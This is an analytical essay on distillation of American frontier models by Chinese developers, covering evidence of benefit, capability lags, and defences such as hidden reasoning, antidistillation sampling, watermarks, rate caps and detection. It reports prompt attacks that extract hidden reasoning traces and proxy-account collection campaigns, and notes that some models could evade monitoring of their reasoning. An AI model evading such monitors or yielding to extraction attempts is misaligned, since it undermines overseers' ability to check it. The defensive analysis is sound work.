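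ByteDance is a rare example of a company giving up distillation. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. A Chinese technology blog paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let the company keep narrowing the gap with the leaders, but would make it difficult to truly surpass them. He also acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. If he is right on both points, distillation is very useful to a company that is trying to catch up, but much less so to one that wants to lead.

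A distiller can sometimes lead. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus. But Anthropic owned both models and could use unreleased versions as teachers, which an outside distiller can't do.

### What a distiller builds on the way

CNAS argues in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillation copies a teacher model and also gives the distiller a better starting point for its own development work. By its account, a student that has learned from good solutions can solve more of the problems in its reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder examples and develops better strategies. The distiller can then use the improved model to produce training data for the next one.

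The teacher can also help with the later stages by supplying tasks and rewards. CNAS gives the example of converting a whole codebase to another programming language while preserving every interconnected feature, a task that only a very capable grader could judge. Lambert is sceptical, saying that graders are messy to use during reinforcement learning, a model like Fable is too expensive for the purpose, and the samples Anthropic reported were too few to matter much. He wrote this before Anthropic published its much larger September counts.

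Buying outputs also saves compute. Lambert's team used millions of hours of chip time on a US government supercomputer, as well as cloud credits, to generate synthetic data for its Olmo 3 model. A company that buys such data through an API leaves that computation to the teacher model's owner and can keep its own chips for experiments. It also pays as it goes, without committing a large sum to a research cluster. Lambert thinks this explains much of the appeal for Chinese companies, which have more money than they can spend on chips.

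American developers get some of their best training data by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren describes this as distilling from humans, and thinks Chinese companies prefer to distil from models because it is far cheaper. CNAS sees China's weak expert-data industry as a sign of dependence. Beren replies that China has plenty of experts and could build such an industry quickly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large ones with their own data. If so, distillation would save a rich country money and time on something it could obtain anyway, and would be most valuable to a poorer outer member.

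Distilling well also takes research. Lambert notes that a particular teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for reasons that are hard to predict, and he expects Chinese companies to have become very good at handling this. A company that solves such problems, then builds the software and tasks for its own reinforcement learning, has people and tools it can still use after its API access ends. It may acquire much of the ability to develop models by learning how to use the outputs, though the outputs alone don't provide that ability.

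### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Existing estimates are therefore informed guesses that differ widely.

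Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Hindustan Times that the gap between Chinese and American models, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States at all. Following includes distillation, but also reusing methods that American companies have proved, buying the same training tasks more cheaply, reading their blog posts and stealing their secrets. If these together save China about seven months, distillation alone must save less, and Khan's figure looks high unless the other channels contribute little.

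Epoch AI looked at several examples to estimate how much compute distillation saves. One was Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on the saving, since distillation was only part of the method. It guessed, with little confidence, that distillation can multiply a company's effective compute several times across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on narrow ones. If the factor were four, a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute would still trail them, but it would perform as though it had two-fifths.

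Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in Chinese companies' post-training, though he thinks the data could be useful. He estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. By August he thought distillation was becoming less important because companies had scaled up reinforcement learning, which now accounted for more of a model's final performance. Beren also thinks commentators have oversold the effect of distillation, and that Chinese progress wouldn't suffer greatly if API access ended.

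Their strongest argument concerns the order of training, and larger collection figures don't refute it. If fine-tuning only gives a model its start, ten times as much fine-tuning data won't necessarily improve it ten times as much. CNAS's best argument is that skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't keep paying for distillation if they gained nothing from it. That's persuasive evidence of a benefit, but not of a large one, since a company might willingly pay a few million dollars to save a few weeks.

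One US official told Reuters, in a report The Straits Times carried, that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor. The available evidence fits her view better, though it doesn't rule out the official's.

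### What a lag can and cannot show

The usual evidence for dependence is that Chinese and open-weight models stay a few months behind the best American ones. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Other measurements give longer lags.

| What Epoch AI compared | Period | Lag |
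|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese and American models, general capability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber capability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A follower's lag is the time between the leaders first reaching a score and the follower matching it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the upper end is above the central estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi. The lag of a single model can therefore be very uncertain.

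Public tests may also understate the gap between leading models and their followers. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison with privately held tests, suggests that they do so by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would be nearer eight months.

Even an exact measure of the lag wouldn't show what caused it. A company that trains on American models' outputs could trail the frontier by four months, and so could one that rents chips abroad, hires researchers from American companies and copies published methods. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into those developed at home and those derived from the United States, and distillation is one of several items in the second group. Open-weight models are also a poor proxy for the accused companies' models,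 since they include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and exclude some of Alibaba's strongest Qwen models.

CNAS notes that Chinese models come closest to American models on tests of software engineering and similar skills, and lag more on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This pattern could be a sign of distillation if technical skills are easier to copy, but it could also result from a decision to spend scarce resources on skills that customers pay for.

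The history of the gap doesn't settle the matter either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a companion to the Washington think tank's October 2026 report, puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It later puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. The gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1, long before the 2026 campaigns in which Anthropic counted the most exchanges. This doesn't show that distillation was unimportant, because earlier collection could have gone undetected. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and acknowledges genuine Chinese engineering gains.

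Cutting off a distiller's access should be a better test, because the distiller should fall further behind if the outputs mattered. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that, after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, the gap might widen to nine months. However, the US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. A wider gap would therefore be hard to attribute to either measure.

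### Distillation as a way around chip controls

Anthropic says that distillation undermines export controls because foreign companies can use it to close the gap that the controls are meant to preserve. It also says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. These claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the work. When a company buys answers through an API, the chips running the teacher model generate them, but the company still needs its own chips to train the student and generate the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

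Chip controls therefore do little to stop a distiller from fine-tuning a model on a small set of good answers. Training the s1 student took less than half an hour on 16 chips. The controls matter much more for reinforcement learning, which according to the Hindustan Times now uses over half of American companies' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The article also says that Chinese companies can copy the skills American models gained from this expensive training. This is true up to a point, since a student can learn from solutions that its teacher learned to produce through reinforcement learning. To improve further, the student has to learn from its own attempts, and it needs chips to generate them.

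Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would hold China back much more than restricting distillation, because getting access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. In a later essay on AI leadership, Anthropic also says compute is the constraint on Chinese companies, since they already have world-class talent. It says they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the chip controls as well as by distilling. This weakens the case for crediting their progress to distillation alone, especially since it comes from a company that has accused them of distilling.

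In a joint project, every answer therefore gives the user some of the benefit of the host's compute. If the project refuses to sell chips to outer members but sells them unlimited answers, they still get part of the benefit that the chip policy was meant to withhold.

### The model as a research worker

A frontier model can help a country develop AI even if none of its text enters a training set. It can write training software, find out why an experiment failed, make chips run more efficiently or explain a published method. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, point out that better coding agents speed up AI development itself. They are writing about agents copied through distillation, but the point applies equally to agents that a customer merely uses. tilmanr and Schaeffer list help from American models separately from distillation, and Anthropic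 describes an example of such help in which Alibaba used Claude as an engineering assistant.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic was assessing its own product and used its own models to make the ratings, but the rise is still strikingly fast.

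The share of research work that Claude leads is different from the resulting speed-up. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude takes time and people have to check its work, or larger if cheap labour lets a company try ideas it would otherwise have skipped.

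An outer member wouldn't automatically get the same benefit. Anthropic can use models before it releases them, on its own code and with many chips for testing ideas. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, and argues that more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments at once. API access somewhat reduces the number of chips a member needs, because its AI researchers run on the host's chips and it needs its own only for the experiments.

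### A state that never distils

An outer member with several thousand advanced chips, a good team of engineers and an open-weight base model could comply fully with a ban on distillation. It would keep all of the project's model's answers out of its training data, and would never use that model to grade a student model or write the student's tasks. Its engineers could still use the project's model all day for everything else.

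Suppose the team used to need twelve months to produce a new model, with eight spent on engineering and four on experiments and training runs that had to wait for chips. If the project's model halves the engineering time, the cycle falls to eight months, and the state can produce three models in the time it once needed for two. If engineering takes only one month, the cycle falls to five. Unless the project's model also makes the experiments more efficient, the state can't get below four months without more chips.

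This state has no copy of the project's model, and its lag may not shrink, since the host can use the same model or a better one with far more chips. But the state has become better at developing AI, and in Epoch AI's terms it has help with invention, which is the only way to overtake the leaders. A state that distilled the model would probably catch up faster at first, while the state that keeps the ban on distillation gets more practice at original work, although a shortage of chips may still keep it from reaching the frontier.

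The ban's scope is unclear. If the project's model writes a program that generates a million mathematics problems, those problems could all be training data even though the program isn't. A rule against training on the model's answers would probably allow training on the problems, while a rule against using its outputs to train another model arguably wouldn't. The same ambiguity arises if the model writes filters that choose which web pages go into pre-training.

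If the host later cuts off access, the state keeps its software, its models and its engineers' experience. It loses the artificial researchers, except to the extent that its own models can now replace them. To prevent the state from making these gains, the host would have to refuse all help with AI development. Such a refusal would be hard to apply precisely, because a hospital that trains a small model to read scans needs much the same help with data, debugging and chips.

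## Withholding the parts of an output that teach most

A host that lets other countries use its model can still decide how much of each output to show them. It can withhold the model's probabilities, replace the reasoning trace with a summary, or reword the text so that it makes poor training data. Each measure makes the model somewhat less useful to honest users, and a distiller with enough chips for reinforcement learning can make up for much of what the host withholds.

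### Token probabilities

Hiding token probabilities stops a distiller from matching the teacher's whole distribution or using the teacher to score the student's text token by token. Hiding them also makes it harder to recover weights the way Carlini and colleagues did.

Honest users lose a measure of the model's uncertainty when the API returns only text. Suppose a hospital uses the model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. A letter that the model gives a 51% probability of being urgent deserves a second look much more than one at 99%, but both come back as "urgent". The hospital could ask the same question several times and count the answers, but this would cost several times as much.

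Withholding probabilities is the easiest measure to justify, because the loss to users is modest and most of them never look at probabilities. But a student model can still be trained on the text, and the s1 student improved greatly from a thousand text examples.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

The leading American providers keep the full reasoning trace on their own servers and return a summary. In November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study of how much protection this gives. The company trained student models, all starting from the same pretrained model, on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. Some students saw what users normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's interactions with its tools. Others had the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

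After fine-tuning, the students with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then gave the students some reinforcement learning. After that, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, exact traces kept their advantage only at the largest inference budget tested, where a student could spend the most computation on a task. With less computation, the student trained on visible outputs did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says more loosely that the advantage persisted at higher budgets, and omits the reversal at lower ones.

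OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive cyber capabilities. That is a fair reading of the result at the largest budget, which may matter most because a state planning a cyberattack can let a model work on one target for a long time. However, the study measured what exact reasoning traces add to visible outputs. How much the student models learned from the visible outputs is a separate question, and it matters more for an output tier.

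*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the advantage shrank. It found that distillation mainly raises the chance that a student solves a problem at least once in many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then makes the successes more frequent. Suppose a student trained on exact traces solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts, and a student trained on summaries solves it in only 2%. On a test that allows one attempt, the student trained on exact traces looks five times better. But in 64 attempts, the student trained on summaries has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, and a single success gives reinforcement learning something to reward.

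Their experiments fit this explanation. They trained a student with 3 billion weights on material derived from summaries of an open model's reasoning, and compared it with a student trained on the full traces. The student trained from summaries did worse after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same on the two harder of three mathematics tests, though training from summaries sometimes made students forget more of what they needed for the easiest test. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using the summaries and answers that the companies' APIs return.

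These students were small, and all the tests were in mathematics. A small student may have so much to learn that rough guidance helps it as much as exact guidance, while a student close to the frontier may need the details that a summary omits. OpenAI's result at the largest budget is some evidence for this.

A tier that showed only summaries of the traces would therefore slow a distiller down without stopping it. It would protect the host most against members that can fine-tune a model but lack the chips for much reinforcement learning, so hiding the traces works best alongside chip controls.

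### Keeping the hidden part hidden

Showing users a summary protects the reasoning trace only if they can't get the model to reveal the full trace. Earlier protections failed, and distillers obtained hidden reasoning from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026.

OpenAI says it has strengthened these protections in GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. The company trained the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, while still explaining its answers to people who ask for ordinary reasons. Classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories, check the prompts and outputs, including any data the model passes to outside tools. The API also limits where the hidden reasoning can be reused.

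To test this, OpenAI had six attacker models try to extract reasoning and adapt their attempts to the responses. Some attempts targeted reasoning from an earlier request, and others targeted reasoning from the current one. The last column of the table shows how many attempts a distiller would need to collect a thousand traces, the size of the s1 dataset, if every success produced one complete trace.

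| Target of the attack | Success against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts per 1,000 traces, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1,850 and 500,000 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4,400 and 111,000 |

This is a large improvement. If a distiller sends half a million prompts that try to extract reasoning, each one is also a chance for the provider to notice. But the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. If every one of those exchanges were an extraction attempt and the provider failed to react, a success rate of 0.2% would still produce about 6,000 traces a day.

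The figures also come from OpenAI's assessment of its own product, for which it designed the test and chose the attackers. An average over six attackers can hide one that does much better than the others, and real distillers will have months to look for a method the automated attackers missed.

Anthropic has tightened its protections too, along with adding more detection and charging for requests that Claude refuses. According to the Hindustan Times, it says these measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, but that the effect may not last and that it might lose 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result. Even a 99% cut would leave 1.9 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September, more than the 1.2 million examples in the largest dataset that Guha and colleagues used. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures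 are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse.

### Text that spoils a student's training

A provider could show the reasoning in a form that is bad to learn from, instead of hiding it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this as the teacher generates each token. The method favours tokens that are plausible under the teacher's predictions but would harm a model trained on them.

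The provider doesn't know what student a distiller will use, so it uses a model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Each candidate v for the next token gets a score:

score(v) = log p(v) / τ + λ · Δ(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token and τ is the temperature. Δ(v) measures how much worse the proxy would become at a chosen task, such as solving math problems, after a small training step on that token. The provider sets λ, the weight given to this harm. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and the teacher samples from them.

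Running a training step for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues therefore make a second copy of the proxy in advance, with its weights moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. They estimate the harm as

Δ(v) ≈ (log p₋(v) − log p₀(v)) / ε

where p₀ is the probability from the proxy, p₋ is the probability from the worsened copy, and ε is the size of the change to the weights. Tokens that the worsened copy prefers are those that would push the proxy in the same direction. The provider only has to run the two proxies alongside the teacher.

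The teacher that had to finish "She poured the tea into the" shows what λ does. The adjustments here are invented.

| Next word | Ordinary probability | λ · Δ | Adjusted probability | Adjusted probability if λ is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 72.7% | −0.5 | 49.3% | less than 0.1% |
| mug | 26.8% | +0.5 | 49.3% | 26.9% |
| carpet | 0.5% | +1 | 1.5% | 73.1% |

A small λ makes the teacher write "mug" more often, which a reader doesn't notice, but a large λ makes it write nonsense, such as tea being poured into the carpet.

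Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy. They compared it with a cruder method, which raises the teacher's temperature so that it makes more mistakes. Raising the temperature enough to leave the student worse than before training reduced the teacher's own accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the student got just as much worse, but the teacher still scored 70%.

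That is much better than 20%, but the reasoning degrades more than the accuracy. In one sample from a teacher that still scored 82%, the trace reads almost normally. In a sample from a teacher that scored about 71%, the teacher repeats the word "fiber", writes that it wasn't designed to help with sales calculations, and then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also describes correct answers after incoherent or mixed-language reasoning. A user who wanted the trace to check the answer would be better off with an honest summary.

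Reinforcement learning also undoes much of the damage. Javaheri and colleagues trained a small student on text from a teacher with three levels of this protection, which lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three levels made the student worse after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the students trained at the 10% and 30% levels did almost as well as a student of the unprotected teacher, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation. Only the 86% level did lasting harm, but it also left the teacher hardly worth copying.

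A distiller can also give more weight to the most valuable training examples. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested several defences against students trained this way and found that the students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than the usual tests suggest. They also developed a defence that needs less computation and degrades the reasoning less, but concluded that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

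Other researchers have tried to keep reasoning traces useful to human readers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) is based on the observation that people and models use a trace differently. People want the intermediate results but can do without the self-talk between them. The paper's method uses a small model to remove the self-talk and reorder the partial conclusions, which consistently disrupted distillation across students of different sizes. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only the few parts of a trace that influence a student most, so that the rest stays coherent and the distiller is less likely to notice.

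These designs are more attractive than garbled text because the trace stays mostly useful to honest users, but it is doubtful that they would withstand a determined distiller. Javaheri and colleagues say that all the earlier work they know of tested defences immediately after distillation, without any reinforcement learning. They expect any output that preserves the meaning of the reasoning to give a student model a good enough starting point for reinforcement learning.

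They also think that a commercial provider couldn't accept even a 10% loss of accuracy, since customers would leave for a competitor. A joint project with a monopoly on frontier models wouldn't have that problem, so it could impose the loss on its outer members, who would then get deliberately worse medical and engineering advice. Open-weight models would limit how much accuracy the project could take away, because at some point a free model would give better answers.

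### Altered answers for suspected distillers

A provider can reduce the harm to honest users by altering answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation. It might give them degraded text, switch them to a weaker model, or put errors into the answers. The distiller may not find out until it has paid for the data and trained on it. Until then, it has no obvious reason to open a new account, as it would if the provider had closed its old one.

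The drawback is that the provider will often suspect honest users. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and the provider's detector catches 90% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest users. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest users. If all the flagged accounts were equally active, more than nine out of ten altered answers would go to honest users. Those users may act on the subtly bad answers, whereas they could complain if the provider cut them off instead.

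CNAS points out that OpenAI and others sell tools that let business customers distil models with permission. These customers would look much like suspected unauthorized distillers, and altered answers would ruin the models they train. Altering suspects' answers also wouldn't affect the purchased chat logs that Martindale describes, because those come from legitimate accounts, which receive unaltered answers.

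Secretly altering answers would be especially risky in a joint project. If an outer member's health ministry discovered that the host had deliberately given it faulty answers, every other member would have to wonder whether its own answers were faulty too. An open refusal is safer because the user knows what it isn't getting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses many cybersecurity requests, and Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible trade-off for a single dangerous subject. Fewer people need help with cyberattacks than with mathematics, so refusing cyberattack requests does less harm to other users.

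### Marks that survive training

A provider can also watermark its model's text so it can later recognise student models trained on that text. In a common scheme, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and slightly raises the probability of tokens in one half. Anyone with the key can count how often a text uses these favoured tokens.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that fine-tuning a student model on watermarked text can pass the watermark's pattern on to the student. The paper calls this effect radioactivity because the text contaminates the model trained on it. The teacher's owner can then test the student's output for the pattern.

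The owner's evidence becomes stronger with more of the student's text. Suppose a student uses favoured tokens 52% of the time, when an unmarked model would use them 50% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the owner would expect about 520 favoured tokens instead of 500, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 10,000 tokens, the owner would expect about 5,200 instead of 5,000. That is four standard deviations above the average, and chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in 30,000 tests.

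Sander and colleagues found that without a watermark, it is difficult in the most realistic cases to tell whether a student was trained on a particular model's text. A host that wants proof later must mark its outputs from the start. This has little effect on honest users, since the watermark only makes the model somewhat more likely to choose some words over others. But the mark is weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a short numerical answer or much of a computer program.

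A distiller who suspects a watermark can have another model rephrase the text, which often breaks the watermark. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) argues that most API watermarks also produce enough false alarms to let a distiller deny the accusation. It proposes rewriting the teacher's reasoning so that it trains students badly and leaves a mark in them that the owner can verify.

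Even a clear result doesn't show how the marked text reached the student. A host could narrow down the possible routes by giving each outer member a different key, so that it can tell from the mark which member originally received the text.

None of this prevents distillation, because the test requires a student that has already been trained. The test might deter a member that expects to be caught, and it could support an inspection if the inspectors can get enough text from the student.

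### The loss of a check on the model

Some users need the reasoning for purposes other than training. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise models that work on their own. He argues that the trace often gives the first sign that such a process is going wrong, and that without it the process runs longer before anyone notices. For example, an operator who can read an agent's plan to delete a database might be able to stop it in time.

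OpenAI agrees that reasoning traces give monitoring systems useful safety signals. But it also found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, so the traces have become a less reliable check. This weakens the objection somewhat, though the traces are still worth having if the alternative is no warning at all.

The provider can still read the traces it hides from customers, so some supervision remains. That may be enough for a commercial customer. An outer member of a joint project has more reason to worry, because it would be running parts of its government on a model that only a foreign host can inspect. A summary of the traces helps, but the member can't tell what it omits.

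The host could meet most of this objection by running a monitoring program of the member's choice on its own servers. The program would read the full trace and send the member nothing except a warning when something looked wrong. Warnings give a distiller almost nothing to train on. The member would still have to trust that the host was giving the program the real trace, but outside auditors could check this.

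### What answers and actions still teach

Final answers can be good training data even without the reasoning behind them. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation that describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning was hidden, and used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate and process them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

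An answer often has to contain its reasoning to be useful. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a distiller who wants to train a model to write proofs. Javaheri and colleagues note that omitting steps would harm both. The same is true of a repaired program or a legal argument.

Agents reveal even more, since the user can record every file an agent edits and every command it runs. In the web-agent experiment, leaving out the teacher's reasoning reduced the student's performance by only about a fifth.

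Hiding the reasoning trace gives no protection when a distiller has the teacher model grade answers or write programming problems, because the distiller then trains on the final output.

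## Rate limits, identity checks and detection

No matter what a host withholds, it still has to send its users useful answers, which they can save. It can also limit how many answers users get, check their identities and look for signs that someone is gathering training data. These controls can make distillation slower and more expensive for a company using fake accounts, but they do much less to hinder a member state with millions of legitimate users.

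### Caps on each account

A cap on each account works only if the distiller needs many exchanges from each one. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which would be about seven a day over three months. The table below gives later, more precise figures. The first four rows come from Anthropic's September report, and the last comes from the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

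| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | Under 6 |
| July campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 days | About 2 |

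The figures in the last two rows may be too low. Moonshot may have saved only some of the exchanges it relayed, and OpenAI counted only requests that fitted an extraction pattern, so those users may have sent many others. Even so, many people send more than six requests in a day of ordinary use.

A cap of 100 requests a day per account would have interfered with Alibaba and Zhipu, but either could have used more accounts. The number of accounts a distiller needs is the number of exchanges it wants divided by the product of the daily cap and the number of days.

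| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed for 16 million exchanges in 90 days | Accounts needed for 1.2 million exchanges in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,800 | 130 |
| 10 | 17,800 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 178,000 | 13,300 |

Anthropic found a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts, which could have collected 16 million exchanges even if each account had been limited to ten a day. That limit would make the service useless to honest programmers, because a coding agent may send a new request every time it reads a file or runs a test.

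Request caps are more effective when accounts are expensive and short-lived. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new account costs $10 and lasts 20 days under a cap of ten requests a day. It yields 200 exchanges and adds 5 cents to the cost of each, roughly doubling the 4 cents that 2,000 output tokens would cost at $20 per million. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $200 and better detection cut its life to five days, the extra cost would be $4 per exchange, or $64 million for 16 million exchanges. A company might then prefer to pay human experts instead. But a thousand examples, enough for the large gains in the s1 experiment, would still cost only $4,000.

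### Caps on each country

A joint project could also give each outer member a national quota that applies no matter how many accounts its people open. A country with 10 million users who each send ten requests a day would send 100 million requests a day in total.

| Size of the collection | Share of one day's traffic | Share of 90 days' traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exchanges, as in the s1 dataset | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
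| 1.2 million, as in the largest dataset of Guha and colleagues | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 16 million, Anthropic's February total | 16% | 0.18% |
| 151 million, Anthropic's count for Alibaba from May to July | 151% | 1.7% |

The government could give the whole quota to its distillation programme, so preventing it from collecting 16 million exchanges in 90 days would require a quota below about 178,000 requests a day. That would allow each user one request every eight weeks and stop 99.8% of the country's ordinary use. A quota low enough to prevent the collection of 1.2 million exchanges in the same period would allow each user one request every two years.

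The host could instead set the quota slightly above normal demand, so that a distiller would have to compete with honest users for the remainder. With a 5% margin, a distiller could collect 16 million exchanges in a little over three days. Keeping the distiller below 16 million over 90 days would require a margin of less than 0.2%, and traffic probably varies by more than that from one day to the next. A government could also free up part of the quota by telling its ministries to use the model less for a while.

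National quotas work better for small countries. If a country has 100,000 users who average ten requests a day, it sends a million requests a day. 16 million exchanges would equal 16 days of its traffic, which the host would surely notice, but 1.2 million exchanges spread over 90 days would be only 1.3% of its traffic.

### Caps on particular subjects

Since a distiller can aim its prompts at particular skills, a host might set separate quotas for subjects such as mathematics and programming.

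A daily quota could work for a subject that few people ask about. If one request in 10,000 from the larger country posed a competition-level mathematics problem, ordinary demand would be 10,000 such requests a day. A quota of 15,000 would more than cover that demand. A distiller using the remaining 5,000 would need 240 days to collect 1.2 million solutions, though it could collect a thousand within five hours.

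Programming is much harder to ration. If a fifth of the country's requests concerned programming, that would be 20 million a day, and 1.2 million requests would be only 6% of that. Honest customers also want help with programming and tool use, which Anthropic says are among the skills distillers target most.

Even a strict quota on questions about a dangerous subject, such as viruses, may also fail to stop a member from building a model that is good at answering such questions. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI has a similar concern about student models that learn from harmless programming and defensive security work.

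### What detection looks for

Detection is meant to find data collection that stays within the rate limits. A single request is often not enough to identify it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

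Grouping accounts makes such a pattern visible. Suppose ordinary users send a prompt with a certain unusual structure once in every 10,000 requests. An account that sends six requests a day gives the provider almost no evidence. But if 5,000 such accounts share a few payment cards, together they send 30,000 requests a day, and the provider would expect about three to have that structure. If 20,000 do, chance can't explain it.

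Providers therefore look for links between accounts, such as the shared payment methods and synchronised traffic of DeepSeek's accounts. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend comparing each account's usage with what its subscriber pays for, and watching for new accounts that immediately run at their limit or handle as much traffic as a large company. They say Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers. A shared subscription can be in use all night, when a single user would normally be asleep.

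Some data collection is harder to detect. Moonshot's relayed requests came from real customers asking their own questions, so the requests would not share a template. Moonshot's earlier campaign used several kinds of account, which Anthropic said made the coordination harder to see.

Finding the accounts doesn't necessarily end the campaign. Because banning proxy accounts one by one achieves little, Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation and act against the whole operation. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

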